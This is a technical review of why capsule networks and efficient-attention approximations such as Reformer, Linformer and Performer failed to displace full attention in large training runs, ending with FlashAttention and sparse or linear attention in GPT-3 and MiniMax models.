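A capsule network differs from a convolutional one in many ways, so a better score does not show that routing is the cause. Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, isolated the effect of routing. They put a capsule layer on top of a 34-layer convolutional network and tested it with each of five published routing algorithms, including the two from Hinton's group. They then replaced the routing with equal link strengths, or with random ones between 0.8 and 1.2, and left everything else the same. The table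 gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three training runs.

| Routing algorithm | Equal links | Random links | Best result with routing | Ten passes of routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet (2017) | 90.9% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 86.5% |
| EM routing (2018) | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| OptimCaps | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| GroupCaps | 91.4% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| AttnCaps | 93.2% | 93.1% | 83.2% | 42.6% |

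Only GroupCaps did better with routing, and the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. Routing did not help with unfamiliar poses either. Paik and colleagues trained networks on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and tested them on digits rotated by any angle. CapsNet scored 59.1% with routing and 61.7% with equal links. When they trained a network with routing and switched to equal links for the test, accuracy on smallNORB hardly changed.

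In another check, they regrouped the units at random into new capsules and found that this did not harm training. The regrouping should have made a difference if the units in a capsule had jointly described one object.

Part of the problem is that routing reinforces itself. A stronger link pulls the parent's output towards the part's vote, which raises their agreement and strengthens the link again. In the example above, the coupling to parent A rises from 0.50 to 0.80, then to 0.96 on the third pass and above 0.99 on the fourth. Paik and colleagues found that after ten passes almost all links were close to 0 or 1. Routing can therefore turn an uncertain assignment of a part to a parent into a nearly certain one.

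These results conflict with Hinton and colleagues' finding that two extra passes cut the error on smallNORB from 9.7% to 1.8%. The rest of the network probably explains the difference. Hinton and colleagues had one small convolutional layer below several layers of capsules, so the capsules had to do most of the recognition. Paik and colleagues' 34 layers could recognise most objects before the capsules received any input. However, they saw no improvement with a two-layer feature extractor either, though they give no figures for it. Their networks also overfitted on smallNORB, with errors on about 9% of images, so the experiment is weak evidence about that dataset. The CIFAR-10 comparison is more relevant to large models, since a developer would add capsules to a network that was already strong.

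The claims of robustness also weakened. Hinton and colleagues had found matrix capsules harder to fool with subtly altered images than convolutional networks, at least when the attacker could use the capsule network itself to calculate the alterations. Later work found the two about as easy to fool. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network*, compared the two designs component by component on three kinds of robustness and concluded that capsules have no general advantage over a well-chosen baseline.

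### Dead capsules and static routes

Much of the success of deep networks comes from adding layers. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) examined whether adding layers also helps capsule networks. They trained 121 architectures with up to eight routing layers, 81 on affNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79% with two routing layers, 69% with four and 43% with six.

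They then measured how much each capsule's couplings changed from image to image. The score is zero if the couplings never change. Its maximum is the number of working capsules in the next layer, which it reaches if the capsule sends its whole output to one of them at a time and uses them all equally often. The table shows averages over ten networks trained for affNIST, with 16 capsules in each of the first four layers and ten in the last.

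| Layer | Capsules still active | Routing score | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 10.0 |

In the second and third layers, capsules sent their output along much the same routes for every image. A parse tree should differ from image to image, so Mitterreiter and colleagues concluded that the network does not build one. Every capsule in the first layer was active for every image, although a capsule that stands for a part should be inactive when that part is missing. The lengths of the capsule vectors also changed when the digit was rotated or stretched, whereas in theory only their directions should change.

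The falling number of active capsules has a mathematical explanation. During training, the gradient for a capsule's matrix is proportional to the capsule's own output, and the gradient for its output is proportional to its matrices:

∂L/∂W(i, j) = ∂L/∂û(i, j) · u(i)

∂L/∂u(i) = Σⱼ ∂L/∂û(i, j) · W(i, j)

If both the output and the matrices come close to zero, both gradients vanish and the capsule never recovers. The capsules in the last layer avoid this because the loss acts on them directly. In the best affNIST network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead, so their parameters took up memory without contributing anything.

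Mitterreiter and colleagues also compared routing with equal links, and their results are less uniform than their text suggests. On affNIST, equal links scored higher in every architecture they list, in one case 92% against 88%. On CIFAR-10, routing did as well or better in every case. Several of the deeper networks with equal links scored little above the 10% expected from guessing, while the same networks with routing reached 66% to 76%. Routing therefore helped in some networks, but it did not make deeper capsule networks better than shallow ones.

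One cause of trouble in deep capsule networks was easy to fix. Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2021), in *Limitation of Capsule Networks*, proved that a capsule layer cannot distinguish an input from its negative. Changing the sign of every input vector also changes the sign of every vote and output, so the dot products between votes and outputs stay the same, and so do the couplings. The output vectors keep the same length, and the network uses only length to choose a class. A similar proof holds for EM routing. Adding a trained constant, or bias, to the weighted sum of votes breaks the symmetry, and Peer and colleagues report that this allowed deeper networks to train and improved their accuracy.

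The highest ImageNet accuracy that Mitterreiter and colleagues found for any capsule network was 60.07%, from STAR-Caps, a 2019 design. The best transformer-based model they cite reached 90.88%, and the best convolutional network 90.02%. Those two models were much larger, so the gap exaggerates the difference between the architectures. But 60% is roughly what AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning popular, achieved in 2012.

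The original CapsNet could not handle ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels without changes, because it has a separate matrix for every pair of a lower capsule and a class. These matrices take 1.5 million parameters for MNIST. For ImageNet, the same layout would have about 346,000 lower capsules and a thousand classes, so a single routing layer would need 44 billion parameters. Using a different convolutional network below the capsules can reduce their number, as Mitterreiter and colleagues did for their tests, but then ordinary convolutions do more of the recognition.

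### The hardware lottery

Barham and Isard (2019) offer another explanation for why capsules stayed small. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, they argue that the chips and software for machine learning have become so specialised that they hold back research on new designs. Almost all training runs on accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Their speed depends on kernels, programs that engineers tune by hand for one operation on one type of chip. Good kernels exist for matrix multiplication and ordinary convolution. A researcher who needs a different operation has to write a kernel, rely on a compiler to generate one, or build the operation from existing kernels.

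Barham and Isard ran into these problems in their own research on capsules. According to a blog summary of *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, they could run convolutional capsules reasonably well on an ordinary processor but not on accelerators. When they tested compilers on a conventional convolution, even after an hour of searching for a faster version, the generated code could be eight times slower than it should have been. The best practical solution for capsules was to combine operations the software already supported, but this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

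Hooker (2020) made this a general argument in *The Hardware Lottery*. The term describes cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at multiplying matrices. Progress came when researchers began to use GPUs, originally developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

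Hooker uses capsules as a present-day example of a design that may be losing out because of hardware. Developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers design for operations that are already widely used. This makes those operations even faster and alternatives harder to try. Engineers also keep improving the software for popular designs. FlashAttention, for example, runs full attention faster on GPUs. Hooker does not claim that capsules would have won on other hardware, and admits that such counterfactuals are hard to settle.

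### Slow, or not better?

If hardware was the main obstacle, capsule networks should be slow but accurate. If the method itself was at fault, they should perform poorly even when researchers have enough compute to train them.

Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Paik and colleagues compared accuracy after the same number of passes through the data, so hardware speed did not affect the result. Accuracy usually went up when they replaced routing, which accelerators handle badly, with equal links, which take less computation because they skip the repeated updates. Faster chips would not have prevented the dead capsules in Mitterreiter and colleagues' networks either, because the vanishing gradients follow from the equations.

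The slowdown also seems too small to explain nine years without a large capsule model. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, a project at Princeton, Nair and Jiang (2018) rewrote a popular version of CapsNet with compiler-generated kernels and more efficient standard code, which made training 2.2 times faster and classification 3.8 times faster. This does not show how fast capsules could be on a chip designed for them, and CapsNet has only one routing layer. But frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so little more than a year of growth would offset even an eightfold slowdown. A laboratory that believed in capsules could have waited a year or two and run the experiment.

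Some of the computational burden is also inherent in the design. Between two layers of n capsules, each holding d numbers, routing takes on the order of n²d² operations because every pair of capsules has its own matrix. Self-attention takes on the order of n²d + nd² because all tokens share the same matrices. For a thousand vectors of 64 numbers, routing therefore takes about 60 times as many operations, before counting any inefficiency of the chip. Mitterreiter and colleagues suggest that this difference may have contributed to the much greater interest in attention.

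Hardware may still have mattered indirectly, because capsule research depended on finding many small improvements and slow experiments limited how many could be tested. Nair and Jiang found that some popular open-source versions of CapsNet contained mistakes, so outside researchers were not always testing the right method. The bias term was a simple fix for at least one serious defect, and there may be others. With better tools, someone might have found a routing algorithm that works in deep networks, but nobody has demonstrated one, and the failures of the existing designs are well documented.

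Sparse Access Memory, the efficient successor to the neural Turing machine, is a stronger candidate than capsule networks for an architecture that lost the hardware lottery. It was also poorly suited to accelerators, but unlike capsule routing, it had performed as well as the designs it was meant to replace.

### Capsules in 2026

Hinton proposed a different way to form parse trees in 2021, a design called GLOM that doesn't use routing. Mitterreiter and colleagues still listed it as unimplemented two years later.

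Researchers still use the 2017 routing procedure in specialised applications. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) combines it with convolutions at several scales to recognise fruit. Its four datasets have between 2,633 and 55,244 images, all smaller than the MNIST training set that Sabour and colleagues used in 2017. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses capsule networks as components of a method that adds up the predictions of several neural networks.

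*CapsID* (2026) applies capsules to recommendation systems instead of images. Some of these systems give every product a short sequence of codes and train a model to predict the codes of the next product a customer will want. CapsID chooses the codes by routing. A vector representing the product's description produces votes for a set of capsules, and the capsule with the largest coupling supplies the next code. On average, that capsule receives 86% of the weight, and the rest goes to close alternatives. This use avoids the problem of depth in image networks because the capsules only prepare the input for another model.

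As of December 2026, capsule networks have no documented use, in original or modified form, in a frontier run or any other very large run. Mixture-of-experts models also use "routing", but theirs has a different origin and purpose. It mainly saves computation, takes a single step, and does not check whether votes agree.

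## 2019 to 2022: Cheaper approximations of attention

Around 2020, many researchers tried to replace only the transformer's most compute-intensive operation, full attention. This change seemed more likely to reach frontier training than a neural Turing machine or a capsule network, because the rest of the model could stay the same.

Reformer computes only the attention scores that are likely to be large. Linformer compresses the keys and values to a fixed number of rows. The linear transformer and Performer replace softmax with a function that lets them multiply the matrices in an order that takes less computation.

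### Reformer: hashing similar tokens together

Softmax gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a query mainly needs the few keys most similar to it. *Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) proposed finding them by locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors usually share one. Sparse Access Memory had searched its memory slots in a similar way four years earlier.

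To get b buckets, Reformer multiplies each vector x by a fixed random matrix R with b/2 columns, and takes the position of the largest entry in the result and its negative:

h(x) = argmax([xR; −xR])

Suppose there are four buckets and xR is (0.9, 0.3). The full list is (0.9, 0.3, −0.9, −0.3), and the first entry is the largest, so x goes into bucket 1. A similar vector with xR = (0.8, 0.4) also goes into bucket 1, while one with xR = (−0.2, −0.9) goes into bucket 4.

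Reformer uses each token's query vector, scaled to length one, as its key, so a token's query and key always land in the same bucket. It then sorts the tokens by bucket and cuts the sorted list into chunks of equal size, typically 128 tokens. Each token attends to tokens from its own bucket that are in the same chunk or the one before. Similar vectors can still land in different buckets, so Reformer repeats the procedure with several random matrices and combines the results. Kitaev and colleagues state that the computation grows in proportion to n log n for a sequence of n tokens.

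Reformer also saves memory with reversible layers, which work on two streams of activations, x₁ and x₂:

y₁ = x₁ + Attention(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + FeedForward(y₁)

During training, the program can recover x₂ by subtracting FeedForward(y₁) from y₂, and then x₁ by subtracting Attention(x₂) from y₁, so it does not have to store every layer's activations.

Kitaev and colleagues reported that a three-layer Reformer performed on par with a three-layer transformer on 64,000-character passages of Wikipedia and on images of about 12,000 values. They also trained Reformers with up to 20 layers, but had no baseline for them because the ordinary transformer was too slow and needed too much memory. Their 12-layer model had roughly 140 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

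### Linformer: compressing keys and values

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linformer*, started from an observation about trained transformers. In a text of 512 tokens, the table of attention weights has 512 rows and columns, but a much simpler table, built from 128 components, holds most of the same information. They therefore shortened the list of keys and values before computing any scores:

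softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ/√d)·FV

E and F are trained matrices with k rows and n columns. Multiplying by them turns n keys and n values into k mixtures of each. The table of scores is now n by k, so the computation is proportional to nk. If k stays the same for longer texts, the computation grows linearly with n.

Wang and colleagues tested Linformer in a 12-layer network based on RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words. They trained it on 3.3 billion words and fine-tuned it on four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. At 512 tokens, RoBERTa averaged 92.25% on these tasks. Linformer averaged 91.75% with k = 128 and 92.08% with k = 256, or 92.30% when all layers shared a single projection matrix. With k = 128, it processed inputs 1.5 times as fast as the transformer at 512 tokens and 20 times as fast at 65,536. However, the speed tests used random data, and the perplexity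 tests stopped at 4,096 tokens.

According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), Linformer works empirically, but its theoretical justification depends on very restrictive assumptions.

More seriously, each compressed key mixes tokens from the whole text, including later ones. A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, and masking cannot remove them once they are mixed in. Linformer therefore suits models like RoBERTa, which process a whole text at once, but not GPT-style models, which came to dominate frontier training. E and F also have one column per position, which fixes the maximum text length in advance.

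### Linear transformer: changing the order of multiplication

Attention weights each value by the similarity between a query and a key, and the usual measure of similarity is exp(q·k/√d). Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced it with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function that turns a vector into a list of positive numbers. Without the softmax, attention is a plain product of three matrices, apart from a division that makes each token's weights add up to one. The order of multiplication does not affect the result:

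(φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V = φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV)

The left side requires the n-by-n table, while the right side uses φ(K)ᵀV, a small matrix whose size does not depend on n. If φ produces C numbers and each value vector has d, the number of operations is proportional to nCd, which is linear in n. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a φ that turns each positive number x into x + 1 and each negative one into eˣ, so C equals the length of the key.

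This form can also predict the next token. The model keeps a running sum S of the keys and values so far, and a running sum z of the keys alone:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

outputᵢ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀSᵢ / φ(qᵢ)ᵀzᵢ

The layer is therefore a recurrent network with S and z as its state, and generating a token takes the same time and memory however long the text already is. Unlike a classic recurrent network, it can process all positions in parallel during training, because the update of S does not depend on the layer's earlier outputs. However, it cannot erase anything from S, whereas a neural Turing machine could erase from its memory with its write head.

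Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that their linear model performed similarly to the ordinary transformer and generated output up to 4,000 times as fast. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, their 8-layer model needed 0.644 bits to encode each pixel, against 0.621 for softmax attention (lower is better). For colour photographs of 3,072 values, they trained 16-layer models for a week each on one GPU. The linear model processed three times as much data as the softmax model in that time and did slightly better, at 3.40 bits per value against 3.47. In speech recognition it did worse by a larger margin, getting 8.08% of speech sounds wrong against 5.12% for softmax.

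The figure of 4,000 comes from the colour photographs. It overstates the advantage because the baseline recomputed the keys and values of earlier pixels at every step, whereas transformers normally store them during generation.

### Performer: approximating softmax with random features

No φ of finite length can reproduce the exponential in softmax exactly. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, approximated it with random vectors. If ω is a random vector whose entries come from a standard normal distribution, then

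exp(q·k) = average over ω of exp(ω·q − ‖q‖²/2)·exp(ω·k − ‖k‖²/2)

Here q and k already include the usual scaling. The first factor depends only on the query and the second only on the key, so Performer can draw m random vectors and use the m factors as φ. Its running time is proportional to nmd. Earlier random-feature methods used sines and cosines, which can be negative. Because most attention weights are close to zero, their estimates could fall below zero, which made training unstable. Choromanski and colleagues used features that are always positive, and reduced the error by making the random vectors perpendicular to each other.

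The largest test in "Rethinking Attention with Performers" used a 36-layer model with about 75 million parameters, trained on protein sequences. Performer was as accurate as the exact transformer, while Reformer and Linformer were clearly less accurate. A version of Performer with a simpler φ, not designed to approximate softmax, was the most accurate. On images of 12,288 values, a 6-layer Performer matched a 12-layer Reformer. On joined protein sequences of 8,192 tokens, Performer reached about 24% accuracy and an ordinary transformer 19%, but the transformer had to be much smaller to fit into memory.

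### Operations in one layer

The savings depend on the layer's other computation. The counts below are for a layer of width w = 1,024 with 16 heads, whose queries, keys and values each have 64 numbers. Reformer uses eight rounds of hashing, so each query is compared with up to 2,048 keys. Linformer has k = 256 and Performer has m = 256. The counts cover one prediction pass without masking and exclude Reformer's hashing and sorting.

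| Part of the layer | Operations | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 4n²w | 4.1 billion | 41,000 billion |
| Reformer | 8,192nw | 8.4 billion | 840 billion |
| Linformer | 8knw | 2.1 billion | 210 billion |
| Performer | 8mnw | 2.1 billion | 210 billion |
| Linear transformer | 256nw | 0.26 billion | 26 billion |
| Everything else | 24nw² | 25 billion | 2,500 billion |

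At 100,000 tokens, full attention accounts for 94% of the layer's operations, and replacing it with any of the four alternatives reduces the layer's total operations by a factor of 13 to 17. At 1,000 tokens, attention accounts for only 14%, so even removing it entirely would save no more than that. Reformer would double the operations used for attention at this length, because its eight rounds compare each query with more keys than the text contains.

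### Long Range Arena

Each of these designs had its own set of tests, so their results were hard to compare. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, introduced a common benchmark with six tasks:

- ListOps: work out the result of nested operations, such as the maximum or median of a list, in sequences of up to 2,000 tokens.
- Text: decide whether a film review is positive, reading up to 4,000 single characters.
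- Retrieval: decide whether one scientific paper cites another, from 4,000 characters of each.
- Image: classify small grey photographs from a sequence of 1,024 pixels.
- Pathfinder: decide whether a dashed line connects two points in an image of 1,024 pixels.
- Path-X: do the same with 16,384 pixels.

Tay and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and ten alternatives that need less computation on these tasks. The table shows some of the results as percentages, along with each model's training speed relative to the transformer's on texts of 4,000 characters.

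| Model | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder | Average | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 36.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 40.8 | 74.9 | 55.0 | 1.1× |
| Transformer | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 54.4 | 1.0× |
| Performer | 18.0 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 77.1 | 51.4 | 5.7× |
| Linformer | 35.7 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 76.3 | 51.4 | 5.5× |
| Reformer | 37.3 | 56.1 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 50.7 | 0.8× |
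| Linear transformer | 16.1 | 65.9 | 53.1 | 42.3 | 75.3 | 50.6 | 5.6× |

On the Long Range Arena benchmark, BigBird had the highest average score and the transformer the second highest. In BigBird, each token attends to its neighbours, some random tokens and a few tokens that are visible to all. The models' averages were within five points of each other, except for a simple model that attended only to nearby tokens and averaged 46.1%. The averages exclude the Path-X task, which all the models failed.

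The scores were also very low. Random guessing would score 50% on Text, Retrieval and Pathfinder, and an ordinary convolutional network classifies 89% of the grayscale photographs correctly. The models were small, with at most six layers and a width of 512 on ListOps. Tay and colleagues warned that more tuning might change the ranking.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tuned the models again in *FlashAttention* and found that almost all reached similar accuracy. The transformer's score on the Retrieval task rose from 57.5% to 81.6%. The linear transformer, second to last in 2020, now averaged 59.6%, just above the transformer's 59.3%. Linformer remained behind at 54.9%.

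Pretraining made a much larger difference. Tay and colleagues had deliberately excluded it to limit the compute the benchmark required and to measure the architecture alone. In *Never Train from Scratch* (2023), Amos, Berant and Gupta first trained the 2020 transformer to predict missing or upcoming tokens in each task's own data, then trained it on the task as usual. Its average rose from 53.7% to 81.8%, with Path-X now included and failure counted as 50%. This 28-point gain is several times the whole spread of the 2020 ranking.

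Amos and colleagues also compared a larger transformer with S4, a recurrent design for long sequences. Trained from scratch, the transformer averaged 74.3% and S4 86.1%. After pretraining, they averaged 86.2% and 86.8%. Most of S4's apparent advantage came from skipping pretraining, which no developer of large language models does. The 2020 scores are therefore poor evidence for or against designs such as Reformer and Performer, though this comparison doesn't show how those would have ranked with pretraining. Researchers kept using the scores, and *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form* (2025) still compares a new design with them.

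### Few models used long texts

The first reason these designs stalled is that they save much computation only on long texts. BERT, the model behind RoBERTa, processed only 512 tokens at a time, and even at GPT-3's text length, full attention added little to the computation. A developer who switched to an approximation in 2020 would have risked lower quality to reduce computation by a few percent.

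Longer texts would have made the approximations more attractive, but developers had little reason to train on them while attention took so much computation. Wang and colleagues pointed out that even Reformer, designed for long sequences, was faster than the transformer only above 2,048 tokens.

### Fewer operations did not mean less time

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its processors. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory holds 40 or 80 gigabytes and transfers up to 2 terabytes a second. The fast memory holds 192 kilobytes for each of 108 processors and transfers about 19 terabytes a second. The processors stay busy during large matrix multiplications, but during simpler steps, such as softmax, they spend most of the time waiting for data.

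The approximations reduced the number of calculations but often neglected memory traffic. Reformer also has to hash, sort and rearrange its tokens. In Tay and colleagues' tests on Google's TPU chips, it ran at half the transformer's speed with 1,000 tokens and at 80% with 4,000. When Dao and colleagues timed attention alone on an A100, a forward and backward pass over 4,096 tokens took 105 milliseconds with Reformer and 50 with standard attention.

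The linear transformer had a different problem, which was memory use during training. A straightforward program stores the matrix S after every token to calculate gradients, much as neural Turing machines stored a copy of their whole memory at every step. Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided this by deriving the gradients by hand and writing about 200 lines of custom GPU code.

Performer, Linformer and the linear transformer were all much faster than the transformer at 4,000 tokens, so lack of speed does not explain why developers passed over them. Part of their advantage probably came from the inefficiency of the baseline. Linformer ran 1.5 times as fast even at 512 tokens, where attention accounts for only about a tenth of the operations in a model like RoBERTa-base, so saved operations cannot explain the whole speedup. Standard programs also wrote the whole table of attention scores to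 the GPU's main memory and read it back several times, and Linformer's table was much smaller.

### Approximation and recall

Language models often need to find one earlier token, such as a name or a number. Full attention does this well because softmax can put almost all of the weight on a single key. Approximations tend to lose accuracy on this kind of lookup.

Kitaev and colleagues tested recall with a one-layer model that had to repeat a sequence of 511 symbols. The model was 100% accurate with full attention. Reformer reached 77.9% with one round of hashing, 98.1% with two and 99.9% with four. Extra rounds can recover nearly all of the lost accuracy, but each one adds computation, and eight rounds at this length take more operations than full attention.

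Performer's weakness follows from its mathematics. With m independent random vectors, the typical error of an estimated similarity, as a fraction of its true value, is

√((exp(‖q + k‖²) − 1)/m)

If the query and key are identical and their score is 1, then ‖q + k‖² is 4, and the error with 256 random vectors is 46%. If the score is 3, ‖q + k‖² is 12 and the error is 25 times the true value. If the key has the same length as the query but points the opposite way, the error is zero. The estimate is therefore more reliable for tokens that hardly matter than for strong matches. Making the random vectors perpendicular to each other reduces the error somewhat, and a model can adapt during training by relying less on sharp attention.

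Small errors also grow from layer to layer. When Choromanski and colleagues moved the weights of a trained transformer into a Performer, its accuracy dropped to 7% but recovered after a little more training. On a collection of books, Performer matched the transformer only if it regularly drew new random vectors.

The linear transformer stores all the text it has processed in S, which has 64 rows per head in the example above. At most 64 keys can be perpendicular to each other in 64 dimensions, so in a longer text a query also retrieves values that belong to other keys. The linear transformer's φ is also always positive, so no two keys are ever exactly perpendicular. This may be why the linear transformer and Performer scored only 16% and 18% on ListOps, which depends on exact symbols, but did well on Text, where the overall content is enough.

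None of these tests involved a large language model. When Google researchers later trained several architectures at a range of sizes, Performer scaled poorly.

### FlashAttention: exact attention without the traffic

FlashAttention, a program by Dao and colleagues, reduced memory traffic without changing the mathematics of attention. It divides the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the fast memory. It loads one block of keys and values at a time, computes their scores with a block of queries, and updates the output, so it never writes the full table of scores to main memory.

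The difficulty is softmax, which divides each exponential by the sum over all tokens, and that sum is unknown until the last block. FlashAttention therefore stores two extra numbers for each query: the highest score so far, μ, and the sum of exponentials relative to it, ℓ. If two blocks have the values μ₁, ℓ₁ and μ₂, ℓ₂ and the outputs o₁ and o₂, the program combines them as follows:

μ = max(μ₁, μ₂)

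ℓ = exp(μ₁ − μ)·ℓ₁ + exp(μ₂ − μ)·ℓ₂

o = (exp(μ₁ − μ)·ℓ₁·o₁ + exp(μ₂ − μ)·ℓ₂·o₂)/ℓ

In "The cat sat down", the scores of "sat" were 0 with "The", 2 with "cat" and 1 with itself. If the first block contains "The" and "cat", its highest score is 2 and its sum is exp(−2) + exp(0) = 1.135. The second block contains only "sat", with a highest score of 1 and a sum of 1. The combined sum is 1.135 + exp(−1) = 1.503. Dividing exp(−2), 1 and exp(−1) by this sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, the same as before.

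Training normally needs the table again to calculate gradients. FlashAttention recomputes it block by block from the stored μ and ℓ, which takes more operations but less time. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on the attention of a medium-sized GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of operations | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
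| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Kitaev and colleagues had already described half of this idea in the Reformer paper. To run their baselines on long texts, they computed full attention one query at a time and recomputed it for the gradients, so memory use grew only linearly with length. They thought this might be less efficient, and presented it only as a way to run the comparison. FlashAttention achieved the same memory saving while also running faster than standard attention.

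Training a small GPT-2 took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 4.7 days for Nvidia's optimised software and 9.5 days for the widely used Hugging Face version. All three reached a perplexity of 18.2. With texts four times as long, FlashAttention took 3.6 days and the perplexity fell to 17.5. Developers could therefore train a better model on longer texts, in less time than Nvidia's software needed for the shorter ones, without approximating attention.

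### What was left for the approximations

The table shows the times Dao and colleagues measured, in milliseconds, for one forward and backward pass of attention alone, without masking. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

| Tokens | Standard | FlashAttention | Reformer | Linformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 25.9 | 1.3 |
| 4,096 | 50.4 | 30.1 | 105.0 | 6.1 |
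| 8,192 | – | 118.5 | 215.1 | 11.9 |
| 65,536 | – | 7,492.9 | – | 100.5 |

FlashAttention was faster than Reformer at every length up to 8,192 tokens that both could handle. Linformer became faster than FlashAttention at a length somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens, but it cannot predict the next token. FlashAttention also removed the approximations' memory advantage. At 4,096 tokens it used 0.8 gigabytes, compared with 17 for standard attention and 1.7 for Linformer.

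On Long Range Arena, FlashAttention made the transformer 2.4 times as fast as the standard version. The linear transformer was 2.3 times as fast, Performer 1.8 times and Reformer 1.3 times. Of these approximations, only Linformer was slightly faster than FlashAttention, at 2.5 times, and it was less accurate. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes FlashAttention and its successors as exact methods that are competitive in speed with approximate ones.

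This comparison was somewhat unfair to the approximations, since Dao and colleagues had written their own GPU program by hand and ran the others as published. An approximation can also benefit from a hand-written program. Their block-sparse version of FlashAttention, which skips most blocks of the table, was faster than every other approximation they tested. But each new kind of attention needed its own such program, which gave full attention an advantage like the one Hooker calls the hardware lottery, although full attention was also more accurate.

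With FlashAttention, computation still grew with the square of the text's length. At 65,536 tokens it took 75 times as long as Linformer, and a model that generates text still had to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. But FlashAttention raised the length at which approximation becomes worthwhile from around a thousand tokens to many thousands, and few models in 2022 worked with texts that long.

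### Reformer, Linformer and Performer in 2026

As of December 2026, Reformer, Linformer and Performer have no documented use in a frontier run or any other very large run. They are used mainly in specialised research. *Deep is a Luxury We Don't Have* (2022) used Performer's attention to analyse mammograms and chose it over other approximations for its simplicity. *Do We Need Reformer for Vision?* (2025) adapted Reformer to classify images and compared it with standard vision transformers.

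Later researchers modified the linear transformer's running sum so that old entries could decay or be overwritten, and very large models such as Kimi K3 use descendants of the design.

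## 2019 to 2026: Sparse and linear attention in very large models

Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, reached a frontier run before Linformer, the linear transformer or Performer appeared. OpenAI used it in half the layers of GPT-3, which it published in May 2020. Linear attention and a more flexible kind of sparse attention took years longer to reach frontier runs. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, adopted linear attention in early 2025, dropped it the same year, and then switched to sparse attention.

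### Fixed patterns in GPT-3

In *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019), Child, Gray and colleagues divided attention between two heads. One attends to the previous l tokens and the other to every l-th token before the current one. With 10,000 tokens and l = 100, each head compares a token with at most about 100 others, but information from any earlier token can still reach it in two steps. If l is close to √n, where n is the number of tokens, the computation grows with n√n instead of n².

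This strided pattern suits images, where the value l places back can be the pixel directly above. It did badly on text because the relevant word is rarely an exact multiple of l places back. For text, Child and colleagues split the sequence into blocks of 128 and let all later tokens attend to the last 32 positions of each block, which learn to summarise it. This fixed pattern scored 0.99 bits per byte on 12,288-byte passages of Wikipedia, compared with 1.00 for full attention and 1.13 for the strided pattern (lower is better), and each training step took less than half as long as with full attention. The models in these comparisons had at most 152 million parameters.

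*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3's layers as alternating between full attention and "locally banded" sparse attention, similar to the Sparse Transformer's. A locally banded layer attends only to nearby tokens. GPT-3 therefore used an altered form of the Sparse Transformer that relied on full-attention layers to reach distant tokens.

Making half of GPT-3's layers sparse saved at most 0.7% of the computation, because full attention takes so little computation at GPT-3's text length. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence that a large model can tolerate sparse layers, but not that they work on long texts, where they would save much more.

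Child and colleagues had already examined a 128-layer image model with full attention and found that most layers gave nearly all their weight to a few positions. In some layers, those positions changed with the input, so no fixed pattern could reproduce them.

### MiniMax returns to full attention

MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, mixed full-attention layers with layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention written to run fast on GPUs. In October 2025, MiniMax released M2, which uses full attention in all 62 layers. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens.

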